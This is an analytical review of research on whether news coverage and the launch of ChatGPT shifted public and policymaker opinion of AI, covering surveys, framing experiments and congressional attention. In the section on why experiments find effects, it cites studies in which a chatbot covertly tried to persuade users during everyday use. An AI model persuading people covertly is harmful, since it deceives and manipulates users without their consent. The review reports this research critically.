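The Dutch survey began asking about ChatGPT two months after the launch, too late to detect any change in opinion during the first weeks. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss study, put the same questions to 1,514 people in January and February 2022, ten months before the launch, and to a new sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. It asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision: spotting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants for interview, ending a medical therapy and releasing prisoners.

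Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share that called it "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Support for leaving such decisions to humans alone rose from 18.0% to 25.5%, while support for humans and AI working together in some form fell from 72% to 67%. Opinion depended heavily on the decision. In 2023, about 40% found AI acceptable for detecting fake news, but only about 3% would let it end a therapy without human oversight.

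Over the same period, the share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI roughly tripled, and members of parliament raised the subject far more often. Baumann and colleagues think the press probably played a major part in the change, through stories about chatbots that invent facts or reproduce biases. They may be right, but they did not test this, because they counted articles without classifying their content and did not link people's answers to what they had read. Their suggestion that French and German speakers diverged because their media framed AI differently is also untested.

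First-hand use is a strong rival explanation. By the summer of 2023, 45% of the Swiss respondents had tried ChatGPT, and seeing a chatbot make up a reference gives people a reason to oppose its use in parole decisions. Many other influences could also have affected opinion over the seventeen months. University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable while people with less education became more critical, and women's acceptance fell for five of the seven decisions while men's fell only for loans. News habits, experience with chatbots or worries about work could each produce these differences.

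The Swiss and Dutch results can be reconciled. Swiss respondents answered questions about AI making serious decisions that ChatGPT wasn't built to make, while Dutch respondents rated ChatGPT itself. Swiss opinion may also have shifted mostly in the first weeks after the launch, which the Dutch opinion data don't cover.

Coverage may also have changed nearly everyone's beliefs by the same amount. A linkage study compares heavy readers with light ones. If light readers picked up the same stories from television, colleagues or family, both groups' beliefs would shift together and the study would find no difference between them, however large the shift. A before-and-after survey would detect the shift but could not show what caused it.

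### When the speakers change

Average opinion can also change because different people are expressing their views, which is called a composition effect. Rauchfleisch and colleagues use this effect to explain why opinion of ChatGPT on Twitter became less favorable in the nine weeks after its launch. Programmers tended to join the conversation earlier than people in writing-heavy jobs.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of the programmers who tweet about ChatGPT are positive about it, a fifth of the writers are, and nobody ever changes their mind.

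| | Programmers tweeting | Writers tweeting | Positive tweeters | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 800 | 200 | 400 + 40 = 440 | 44% |
| January | 800 | 1,200 | 400 + 240 = 640 | 32% |

The positive share drops by 12 points, even though more people are positive in January than in December. An analyst can detect this effect by holding the mix of tweeters constant. If the analyst weights January's tweeters so that programmers again make up 80% of them, the share returns to 44%. The analyst can also follow the same individuals over time.

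The later users first tweeted about ChatGPT, the less favourable they were on average. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), each day's delay was associated with a score about 0.001 lower, a modest gap of between 0.06 and 0.13 over the nine weeks. This is fairly direct evidence that newcomers were more critical. The evidence that early users kept their opinions is weaker, because the analysis gives each user a single average score and so cannot show whether someone who was favourable in December had become less so by January.

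The Dutch panel has a mild version of the same problem. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT rated it, and their share of the panel grew from 56% to 88%. The average rating fell from 3.58 to 3.32 between the first two rounds and was back at 3.59 by the autumn. Some of the dip may come from people who had only recently heard of ChatGPT. The Swiss fall in acceptance is harder to explain this way, because Baumann and colleagues weighted both samples to match the population in age, gender, language region, education and politics.

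Reddit posts provide a longer record. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* covers 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities devoted to AI products. Of the posts about a single model or company, 38% were negative and 20% positive. Its three authors, from Delft University of Technology, compared posts from equal periods before and after each release.

The most extreme case looks a lot like a composition effect. Posts about DeepSeek that mentioned no other model rose from 119 in the window before DeepSeek R1's release to 2,253 in the window after it. The negative share rose by 16.0 percentage points and the positive share fell by 8.1. Because there were so many more posts after the release, the before and after figures describe largely different conversations, and the change is poor evidence that DeepSeek's existing users had turned against it.

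GPT-5 is different because much of the anger came from established users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025, the negative share rose by 10.3 points. People complained that their working routines had broken, and some said they had lost a companion. The release of GPT-5.1 partly calmed them. When GPT-4o itself was released, people complained about the publicity, because OpenAI's launch demonstration showed live voice and video features that most users could not yet get. The share of posts about disappointed expectations rose by 19.4 points, the largest increase for any theme at any release. The launch presentation did affect what people thought, but by setting a standard that they could check the product against.

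In Reddit's AI communities, the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46% between late 2022 and late 2025. For Anthropic, it fell from 49% to 27% over the last two years of that period. These communities attract keen, technically minded users, so neither trend is good evidence of what the general public believed.

### Opinion in 2026

Representative polls show that Americans are wary of AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys on the data site Our World in Data because he suspected that the wording of the questions might decide the answers. All five found more negative views than positive ones, though the wording did affect the results. Many people choose a middle option when a poll offers one, as 37% did in a Pew Research Center survey. In the same survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about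 AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

Other polls in the autumn had similar results. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Like the Swiss, Americans were reluctant about AI in medicine, with 60% uncomfortable with its use for tasks like diagnosis and treatment and 30% comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

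Public worry about AI does not obviously follow the news that people are likely to see. In a September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Yet up to late 2024, right-leaning outlets wrote most often about AI escaping human control or ending humanity. The comparison is loose, since the dates differ and there are many other risks to worry about, but this is not the pattern one would expect if readers simply adopted the fears expressed in the news they read. Party loyalty may affect people's views of AI more than news coverage does.

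Public trust in AI rose as news coverage became more negative, according to *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report from the media-monitoring firm Carma. The report analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. Positive coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%, while trust rose from 26% to 30% (*Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds*, Marketing-Interactive, 2026).

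That headline goes beyond what the survey measured. Carma asked people which of five feelings about AI they felt most strongly: excitement, trust, fear and concern, indifference or anger. The 30% is the share who picked trust. Leaving out those who answered "none of these" gives a rise from 28% to 33%, which is why both pairs of figures are in circulation. Someone who trusts AI but fears it more is counted under fear. The trust figure can also rise when people's excitement fades into a calmer trust, even if they don't view AI any more favourably, and Carma did find that excitement had faded in most age groups.

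Sanchis also gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. One is that stories presenting AI as a trusted partner have started to persuade people, which would make the rise an effect of the press. The other is that people now judge AI by their everyday experience of it instead of by the headlines. Carma could not test either explanation because it did not ask respondents which of the outlets they read. The global figure is also a poor guide to opinion in any one country. Only 400 of the 6,300 respondents were American, so a gloomier mood in the United States would barely change the global figure.

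The evidence on young Americans makes the second explanation look too simple. Sanchis cites a Harvard and Gallup study in which 74% of young adults used a chatbot at least once a month, so they have plenty of experience with AI. Yet Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported growing concern among them, particularly about jobs. Another Gallup study that Sanchis cites found that excitement about AI among Generation Z had dropped from 36% to 22% in a year. In that second study, 56% said AI helped them work faster, but 80% thought relying on it now would make learning harder later.

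## Can reading one news story change a person's view of AI?

The Dutch researchers studied people who had chosen their own newspapers, but in a survey experiment, the researchers decide who reads what. They recruit a couple of thousand people online and randomly assign them to groups. One group might read a warning about AI while another reads nothing, and then everyone answers the same questions. Random assignment spreads the optimists, heavy news readers and daily chatbot users roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups' average answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the text is almost certainly the reason.

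Biały and colleagues found this method in 12.4% of the studies they reviewed. On the evidence so far, a single text can change what people say about AI a few minutes later, sometimes by a lot. It mostly changes beliefs about its exact subject and has much less effect on views about policy.

### Mock articles for and against AI

In May 2024, American researchers ran an experiment with 3,165 adults, all of whom read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group then went straight to the questions, while everyone else first read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version presented better diagnoses, safer streets and personalised lessons as benefits of AI. The other described risks in the same areas, for instance that students might no longer learn to write.

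Respondents rated the likely effect of AI on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The favourable article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the warning lowered it by 0.80. A drop of 0.80 is equivalent to four in five readers lowering their rating by one point and the fifth not changing theirs. The warning also increased support for federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. The favourable article did not reduce support for regulation.

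The comparison is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, while the control group had no article and so lost nobody this way. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the two article groups with 829 and 877. If this rule caused much of the gap, the article groups contain fewer impatient people than the control group, which may explain some of the measured effect. Each article also combined many arguments, so the study can't show which of them changed people's minds.

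### One paragraph about electricity

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, used shorter texts on a narrower subject. They divided 2,142 Americans into five groups of about 430. Two groups read a paragraph saying that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by far more with the right policies. Two others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. The fifth group read nothing.

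Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5. The favourable paragraph raised the rating by 20.5 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4.

Points on this scale can be converted into rough shares of people. The published standard errors imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 60 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, which is a crude assumption for a scale with fixed ends, about 56% of the control group gave a rating above zero. Moving the whole curve down by 29.4 points leaves about 36% above zero. The same calculation works for support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which the unfavourable paragraph raised by 5.4 points.

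| | Read nothing | Read the unfavourable paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the environment | about 56% | about 36% |
| Support stricter environmental rules for AI companies | about 79% | about 82% |

One paragraph therefore moved the belief by about 19 percentage points and the policy view by about three. The three-point change is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues count it as statistically significant because they predicted its direction in advance, but it narrowly misses significance under the more common test, which allows for a change in either direction.

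Readers' own views were less negative than the text they read. Brodeur and colleagues asked readers what the unfavourable paragraph said about AI's effect on the environment, and the average answer was below −70. The readers' own average rating was about −21. The paragraph did affect some wider views. People who read it rated AI's effect on humanity 10.5 points lower than the control group did, and they were less inclined to increase their use of chatbots.

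It made almost no difference whether readers saw their paragraph credited to a scientist or to a news report. The source may matter more when people have political feelings about it. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. This evidence is weaker because Engagious was refining campaign messages, not comparing random groups.

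### Messages about a race with China

Researchers have seldom tested the race frame this way. The best-known attempt, from 2019, was part of a survey of 2,000 Americans that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran for GovAI, a research group then based at the University of Oxford. GovAI published the results in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* and the wording in *Appendix B*.

Every respondent read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more. A second group also read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked memo by a national security official. A third read that the race could cause catastrophic accidents, along with a warning from Musk about World War Three. A fourth read the same accident warning, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's views on the dangers of AI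 and its potential for good.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that might worsen the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it lost some of its lead. Only the message quoting Musk made a clear difference, lowering support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the drop at "27%". Because they scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), this probably means 0.27 of a point, equivalent to about one in four readers moving one step down the scale.

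I would not build much on this result. Hawking's version contained the same warning and had no clear effect, so the change may have come from Musk's name, from the words "World War Three" or from chance. Chance is a possibility because the researchers tested three messages on two questions. The experiment also can't show how the race frame itself affects readers, because the control group had read about the race too. Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies, although politicians who use the race frame often present them as alternatives. Respondents' answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05).

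### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how societies assess risk, quotes this line to dispute it. The editorial reflects a common complaint that stories about human extinction draw attention away from biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs, and that this suits the technology companies.

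In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three experiments with 10,800 people to test the complaint that such narratives are a distraction. They preregistered each one, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting the data. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

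Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines each, with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms and the third about benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing style.

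The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If these headlines also distracted readers from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who saw the headlines, compared with the control group.

| Question about present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
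|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How serious would they be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction theory predicts. After correcting for the number of tests, only the +0.18 change is clearly distinguishable from chance. The one change in the predicted direction, −0.42, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the June experiment. The June estimate is precise enough that a fall of much more than 0.2 points on that question is unlikely. In the same experiment, all groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

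This is good evidence that a reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence against the critics' usual complaint, which is mostly about scarce attention. A respondent can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing of the month on extinction can't spend it on hiring algorithms, and a rating scale doesn't capture that trade-off. Hoes's statement to the University of Zurich was more cautious than the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

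Believing in a risk is also different from wanting to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They were looking for effective messages to mobilise the public for AI regulation, so they had reason to report that some clearly outperformed others. But their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines made catastrophe seem more possible without making it people's main worry.

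### Warnings and deadlines

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of the doom frame. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their expectations about AI replacing workers did not shift. The data were inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI, a central worry in the doom frame.

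The researchers assessed the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for the question on society and 37 for the one on safety testing. These figures indicate how confident one can be that answers changed, but they don't measure the size of the change.

The results also don't show why people's answers changed. The study had no control group, so it only compares the same people's answers before and after reading the packet, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. The safety-testing result has another weakness, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, always in the same order. Some of the fall could have come from the later questions prompting more pessimistic answers.

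The main part of the experiment randomly assigned 718 people to read neutral explanations of AI, either with humanlike wording (models that "think" and "make decisions") or without it. The wording made little or no difference. This suggests that a journalist's choice of subject affects readers more than the choice of verbs does, at least in a single sitting.

A story about a new model often implies that some milestone is closer than people thought. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how such timelines affect people in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups each read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group got no date. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing work to technology but hardly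 changed support for retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found the nearer dates hard to believe.

### Why experiments find effects that the Dutch panel did not

Participants in these experiments have to read the text. Brodeur and colleagues dropped the fastest 5% in each group and anyone who could not say what the survey was about, while Hou and colleagues kept only people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Newspaper subscribers, however, may never open an article about AI. The experiments therefore measure how an article affects people who read it, while the Dutch panel came closer to measuring how publishing it affects a newspaper's audience.

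Research on chatbots suggests the same. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly tried to change its users' minds during everyday use for eight weeks, with little effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed a policy issue with an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and their opinions moved by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the setting may not explain the whole gap.

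Experiments also usually show people a text on its own, whereas a real warning about AI may appear beside an article dismissing it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a small, informal poll in which people estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, before and after reading an argument for the danger. In the first round, counterarguments followed each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while seven raised it. In a round of about 500 people without the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The poll was noisy, though. As a check, the pollsters included an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

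People can become more worried about AI after hearing a warning, even when they also hear opposing views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, though they had chosen to attend and there was no control group. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs. If this pattern holds more widely, an article about AI would change more minds among people new to the subject than among the many newspaper readers who have already read a lot about it.

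### How long the effects last

The text experiments described above measured opinions within minutes of reading, and none followed up with readers weeks later. The best available evidence on how long such effects last comes from research on persuasive conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, researchers contacted people again five to ten months after they talked with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

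In a July 2026 pilot for the experiment on covert persuasion, a chatbot argued to some of the 4,423 participants that social media is good for mental health whenever the topic came up, and gave the others a balanced account. During this period, the two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 about three weeks later, then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks. Nine weeks after the chatbot stopped, the difference was 0.03 and no longer detectable.

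Such fading, together with voluntary reading, could make the average effect of a newspaper article too small to show up in the Dutch panel. As a rough calculation, if a warning lowers its readers' opinion of AI by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, as the mock article did, and 60% of that drop remains after three weeks, as in the pilot, then readers' opinion is still 0.48 points lower. If one subscriber in ten reads the article properly (an invented figure), the average drop among all subscribers is 0.48 × 0.10, or about 0.05 points.

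## Did policymakers' views and priorities change after ChatGPT?

Researchers have surveyed the public about AI far more often than they have surveyed politicians. The evidence on American politicians comes mainly from local government, where support for regulating AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. Congress also gave AI much more attention after ChatGPT's launch, though it passed few laws on it. Newspapers covered ChatGPT heavily in the same months, but there is little evidence that their coverage caused these changes.

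### Local officials before and after the launch

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked local politicians the same questions before and after ChatGPT's launch. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, 524 officials completed the survey, and 504 did so in May and June 2023, about half a year after the launch.

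| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| agree that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| agree (Democrats only) | 75% | 84% |
| agree (Republicans only) | 43% | 68% |
| expect AI to be bad for the US up to 2100 | 35% | 55% |
| expect AI to be good for the US up to 2100 | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is too large to be sampling error, which would rarely produce a difference of more than six points with about 500 people in each round. The party make-up of the samples doesn't explain the rise either. Republicans, who were less keen on regulation, went from 55% of the first sample to 59% of the second, which should have lowered overall support slightly.

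Republican support rose by 25 points and Democratic support by nine, although Democratic support had less room to rise because three quarters of Democrats already agreed. In a statistical model that adjusts for age, education, how the area voted and similar factors, Hatz and colleagues found a clear rise in overall support, but the difference between the two parties' rises just missed statistical significance.

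Officials also became more pessimistic about the long run. Hatz and colleagues do not test this change formally, but the 20-point difference is well beyond normal sampling error. Some officials, chosen at random, first read a reminder that children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100, but it made no clear difference to their answers.

Other answers changed less, or less clearly. Hatz and colleagues asked about 15 specific policies, such as taxing companies that use robots or auditing hiring software for bias, and support for none of them changed significantly. An official can agree that government should regulate AI without becoming more supportive of any particular rule. But each official saw only five of the 15 policies, so each policy received only about 170 answers a year, too few to detect a modest change.

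Whether officials' expectations about jobs, democracy and other subjects changed depends on how one treats "I don't know" answers. Hatz and colleagues counted them as neutral in their main analysis and found no significant change in any expectation. When they instead treated them as missing and estimated what each person would have said, officials in 2023 were significantly more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. The second result fits better with the darker view of the long run, and it doesn't assume that people who answered "I don't know" expected AI to have no effect.

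These opinions also had few practical consequences for the officials. Across the two years, more than half said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

### What two separate samples cannot show

CivicPulse drew a new sample each year, so the survey shows that local officials as a group answered differently in 2023, but not which officials changed their minds. The 18-point rise is a net change. It could mean that 18% of officials came to support regulation and none stopped supporting it, or that 25% came to support it and 7% stopped.

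Also, only one survey predates the launch, so support may already have been rising. Annual surveys from 2019 onwards would have shown whether the rise in 2023 was unusual.

The study also has no comparison group of similar officials who lived through the same year without ChatGPT. No such group exists, but the researchers could have approximated one by also asking about another technology, such as drones. If support for regulating drones had also risen by 18 points, a general shift in attitudes toward regulation would be a more likely cause than ChatGPT.

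Even if AI was the cause, there were several major AI developments that year. OpenAI released GPT-4, image generators became popular, and in March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. Their survey, like the Swiss one described earlier, cannot separate the effect of news from that of first-hand use.

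Hatz and colleagues warn that their results for local officials may not apply to state or federal politicians. But local views can still affect policy at higher levels of government. For example, Seattle's AI guidelines influenced law in Washington state.

### Attention in Congress

Members of Congress introduced 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to figures that Hatz and colleagues take from the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) revised the 2023 figure to 171 and counted 221 bills in 2024. Some of the 2023 increase may have come from members reintroducing bills that lapsed when a new Congress began that January. But members introduced still more bills in 2024, the second year of the same Congress, so reintroduced bills can't be the main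 explanation.

The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI changed even more suddenly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts five in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. These counts are better evidence of a sudden change than the survey of local officials, because they cover several years before ChatGPT's launch, when the number grew slowly.

As legislators heard more about AI, the mix of witnesses changed. Industry's share rose from 13% in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35% to 10% and academia's from 26% to 15%.

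The best-known hearing took place on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee alongside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies. Altman suggested a new agency to license the most powerful models. The evening before, he had demonstrated ChatGPT to dozens of House members at a private dinner, so the press was not their only source on it.

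Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings were also still rising across 75 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, the web page for the 2025 edition's policy chapter. Mentions are a broad measure of attention, but they don't show what legislators think of AI, because speeches that welcome AI and speeches that call for banning it both add to the total.

### Attention is not law

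Members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024, and four passed. Stanford HAI counted 27 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2024, and a year later, using a new method, it counted 25 from 2016 to 2025. Both counts come to about three a year, and Stanford HAI's 2026 report still describes the United States as having no comprehensive federal AI law. One of the more substantial laws, the Take It Down Act of 2025, deals with intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. It does not regulate the companies that build large models in the way Altman had proposed.

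State legislatures did much more. They passed 49 AI laws in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. These totals again depend on what counts as an AI law. Stanford HAI's latest tracker includes any law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", even in passing. Hatz and colleagues cite BSA, a software industry group, which counted only 14 state AI laws in 2023, out of 191 bills.

Presidents can act without waiting for Congress. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included reporting requirements for the developers of advanced models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so one of the main federal responses to the year of ChatGPT lasted about 15 months. (The executive actions of 2026 came after a different release, Claude Mythos.)

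Counts of regulations can also hide a change in policy direction. Stanford HAI found that federal regulations on AI rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. The 2025 total includes Trump's order telling agencies to drop rules that stood in the way of AI development, and another that sought to curb state AI laws. Both orders show attention to AI, but they do the opposite of what most local officials said in 2023 that they wanted.

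### The European Union already had a bill

In Europe, attention did lead to binding rules for the companies behind chatbots. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The draft mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and so was a poor fit for models with many uses. The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, also puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to disclose information about their models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce it.

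ChatGPT probably made the EU's rules for general-purpose AI stricter and more urgent, but the idea of regulating such AI came before the launch. The governments of the member states had already included general-purpose AI in their version of the law, which they adopted on 6 December 2022, only six days after the launch, so they must have drafted it earlier. The European Parliament added its own, more detailed duties for the makers of such models in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final compromise that December.

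Timing may help explain the difference between the EU and the United States. When ChatGPT arrived, European legislators could amend a bill that was already well advanced, while Congress had no comparable bill close to passing. A burst of attention seems more likely to change the law when legislators are already working on a relevant bill, although two cases are too few to establish this.

### What it means for the public to "lead" Congress

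Bill counts show that attention rose, but not whose attention rose first. Schiff (2024), a political scientist at Purdue University, studied that question in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*. He used data from January 2017 to December 2019, ending almost three years before ChatGPT's launch. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence", then counted the items in each collection by week.

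Series A leads series B if A's and B's past values together predict B's next value better than B's past values alone. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets about AI (thousands) | 30 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Congress's tweets about AI | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The jumps in weeks 3 and 7 are not predictable from Congress's row alone, but they are predictable with the public's row as well, because each follows a busy week for the public. Congress's row does not help predict the public's, so the public leads Congress by one week.

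One thing can consistently come before another without causing it, as Christmas card sales come before Christmas. In the example, a company might have launched a product in week 2, and ordinary users might have tweeted about it at once while congressional staff took a week to do so. Congress would then be reacting to the launch, and would have tweeted about it even if nobody else had.

### What Schiff found

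The first of Schiff's two methods compares tweets by the public and by members of Congress within the same week. In weeks when the public's tweeting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI. Schiff reports this as a 22% rise over a baseline of 6.66 a week, but his total of 1,477 tweets over three years averages about 9.4 a week, which would make the rise 16%. In weeks when Congress's tweeting was one standard deviation higher, the public posted only 2.4% more tweets.

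That contrast is weaker evidence of mostly one-way influence than it seems, because a same-week comparison cannot show who moved first. Congress's count is also so small that one or two extra tweets make a large percentage increase. The statistical evidence for a link was about equally strong in both directions.

His second method, vector autoregression, is a closer test of whether one group leads another. It predicts each series from the previous two weeks of all three. A rise in public tweeting predicted more tweets from Congress, but a rise in Congress's tweeting did not predict more from the public. The public's activity accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI. An earlier study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues, which Schiff cites, found that the general public did not lead Congress, so AI may be unusual.

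Schiff also sorted the tweets and articles by keyword into three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries. He tested whether the public's influence was strongest on ethics, where many people argue it should have a special say. Public tweets led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but had no detectable influence on ethics or competition. The estimate for ethics was a 13% rise, which could easily have been due to chance, but a modest effect remains possible.

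Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethical questions grew from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share grew only from 5% or 6% to 8%. This also suggests that something other than the volume of public tweeting raised Congress's interest in ethics so quickly. Campaigners, academics and company scandals are all plausible causes, but Schiff did not test them.

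Schiff's "public" is also a small and unusual part of the population. As he acknowledges, people who tweet with #AI are likely to be younger, better educated and more often male than other Americans. He argues that they resemble the people who contact their representatives. He also thinks that few outside influences besides the media and the public would bring AI to the attention of Congress. That is harder to accept, because companies and experts talk to members of Congress directly. Tweeting about an issue also takes little effort compared with voting or holding a hearing on it.

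### Did newspapers lead Congress?

Schiff's study also directly tests whether news coverage is linked to what Congress says about AI. In weeks when the New York Times covered AI unusually heavily, members of Congress posted 13% more tweets about it. The link was stronger for innovation, at 18%, and absent for competition, the subject closest to the race frame. In weeks when Congress tweeted about AI unusually often, there were 8.5% more AI articles, so reporters may have been covering politicians as well as informing them.

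When Schiff put all three series into one model, the newspaper's lead over Congress was smaller than the public's and no longer clearly different from zero. The data are therefore consistent with the press having a modest influence on Congress or none. The newspaper also did not lead the public, so these results don't support the idea that it influenced Congress indirectly through its effect on Twitter users.

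The test of newspaper frames is particularly rough. Schiff counted an article as using a frame if it contained at least one keyword from that frame's list. Long articles are more likely to contain a keyword, and 90% of the Times articles ended up in the innovation category. This method can hardly distinguish an article about AI and economic growth from one that mentions a start-up in passing. One newspaper is also a narrow measure of the news, even if many politicians read it.

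Later work on the chatbot years has taken a different approach. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, examines how presidents and members of Congress discuss AI governance. It applies topic modelling, in which software groups texts by the words they tend to share, to speeches and congressional records. This can show which themes politicians raise, but not whether newspapers raised them first. Testing that would also require dated news articles on the same themes, and a record of model releases to distinguish reactions to the coverage from reactions to the product.

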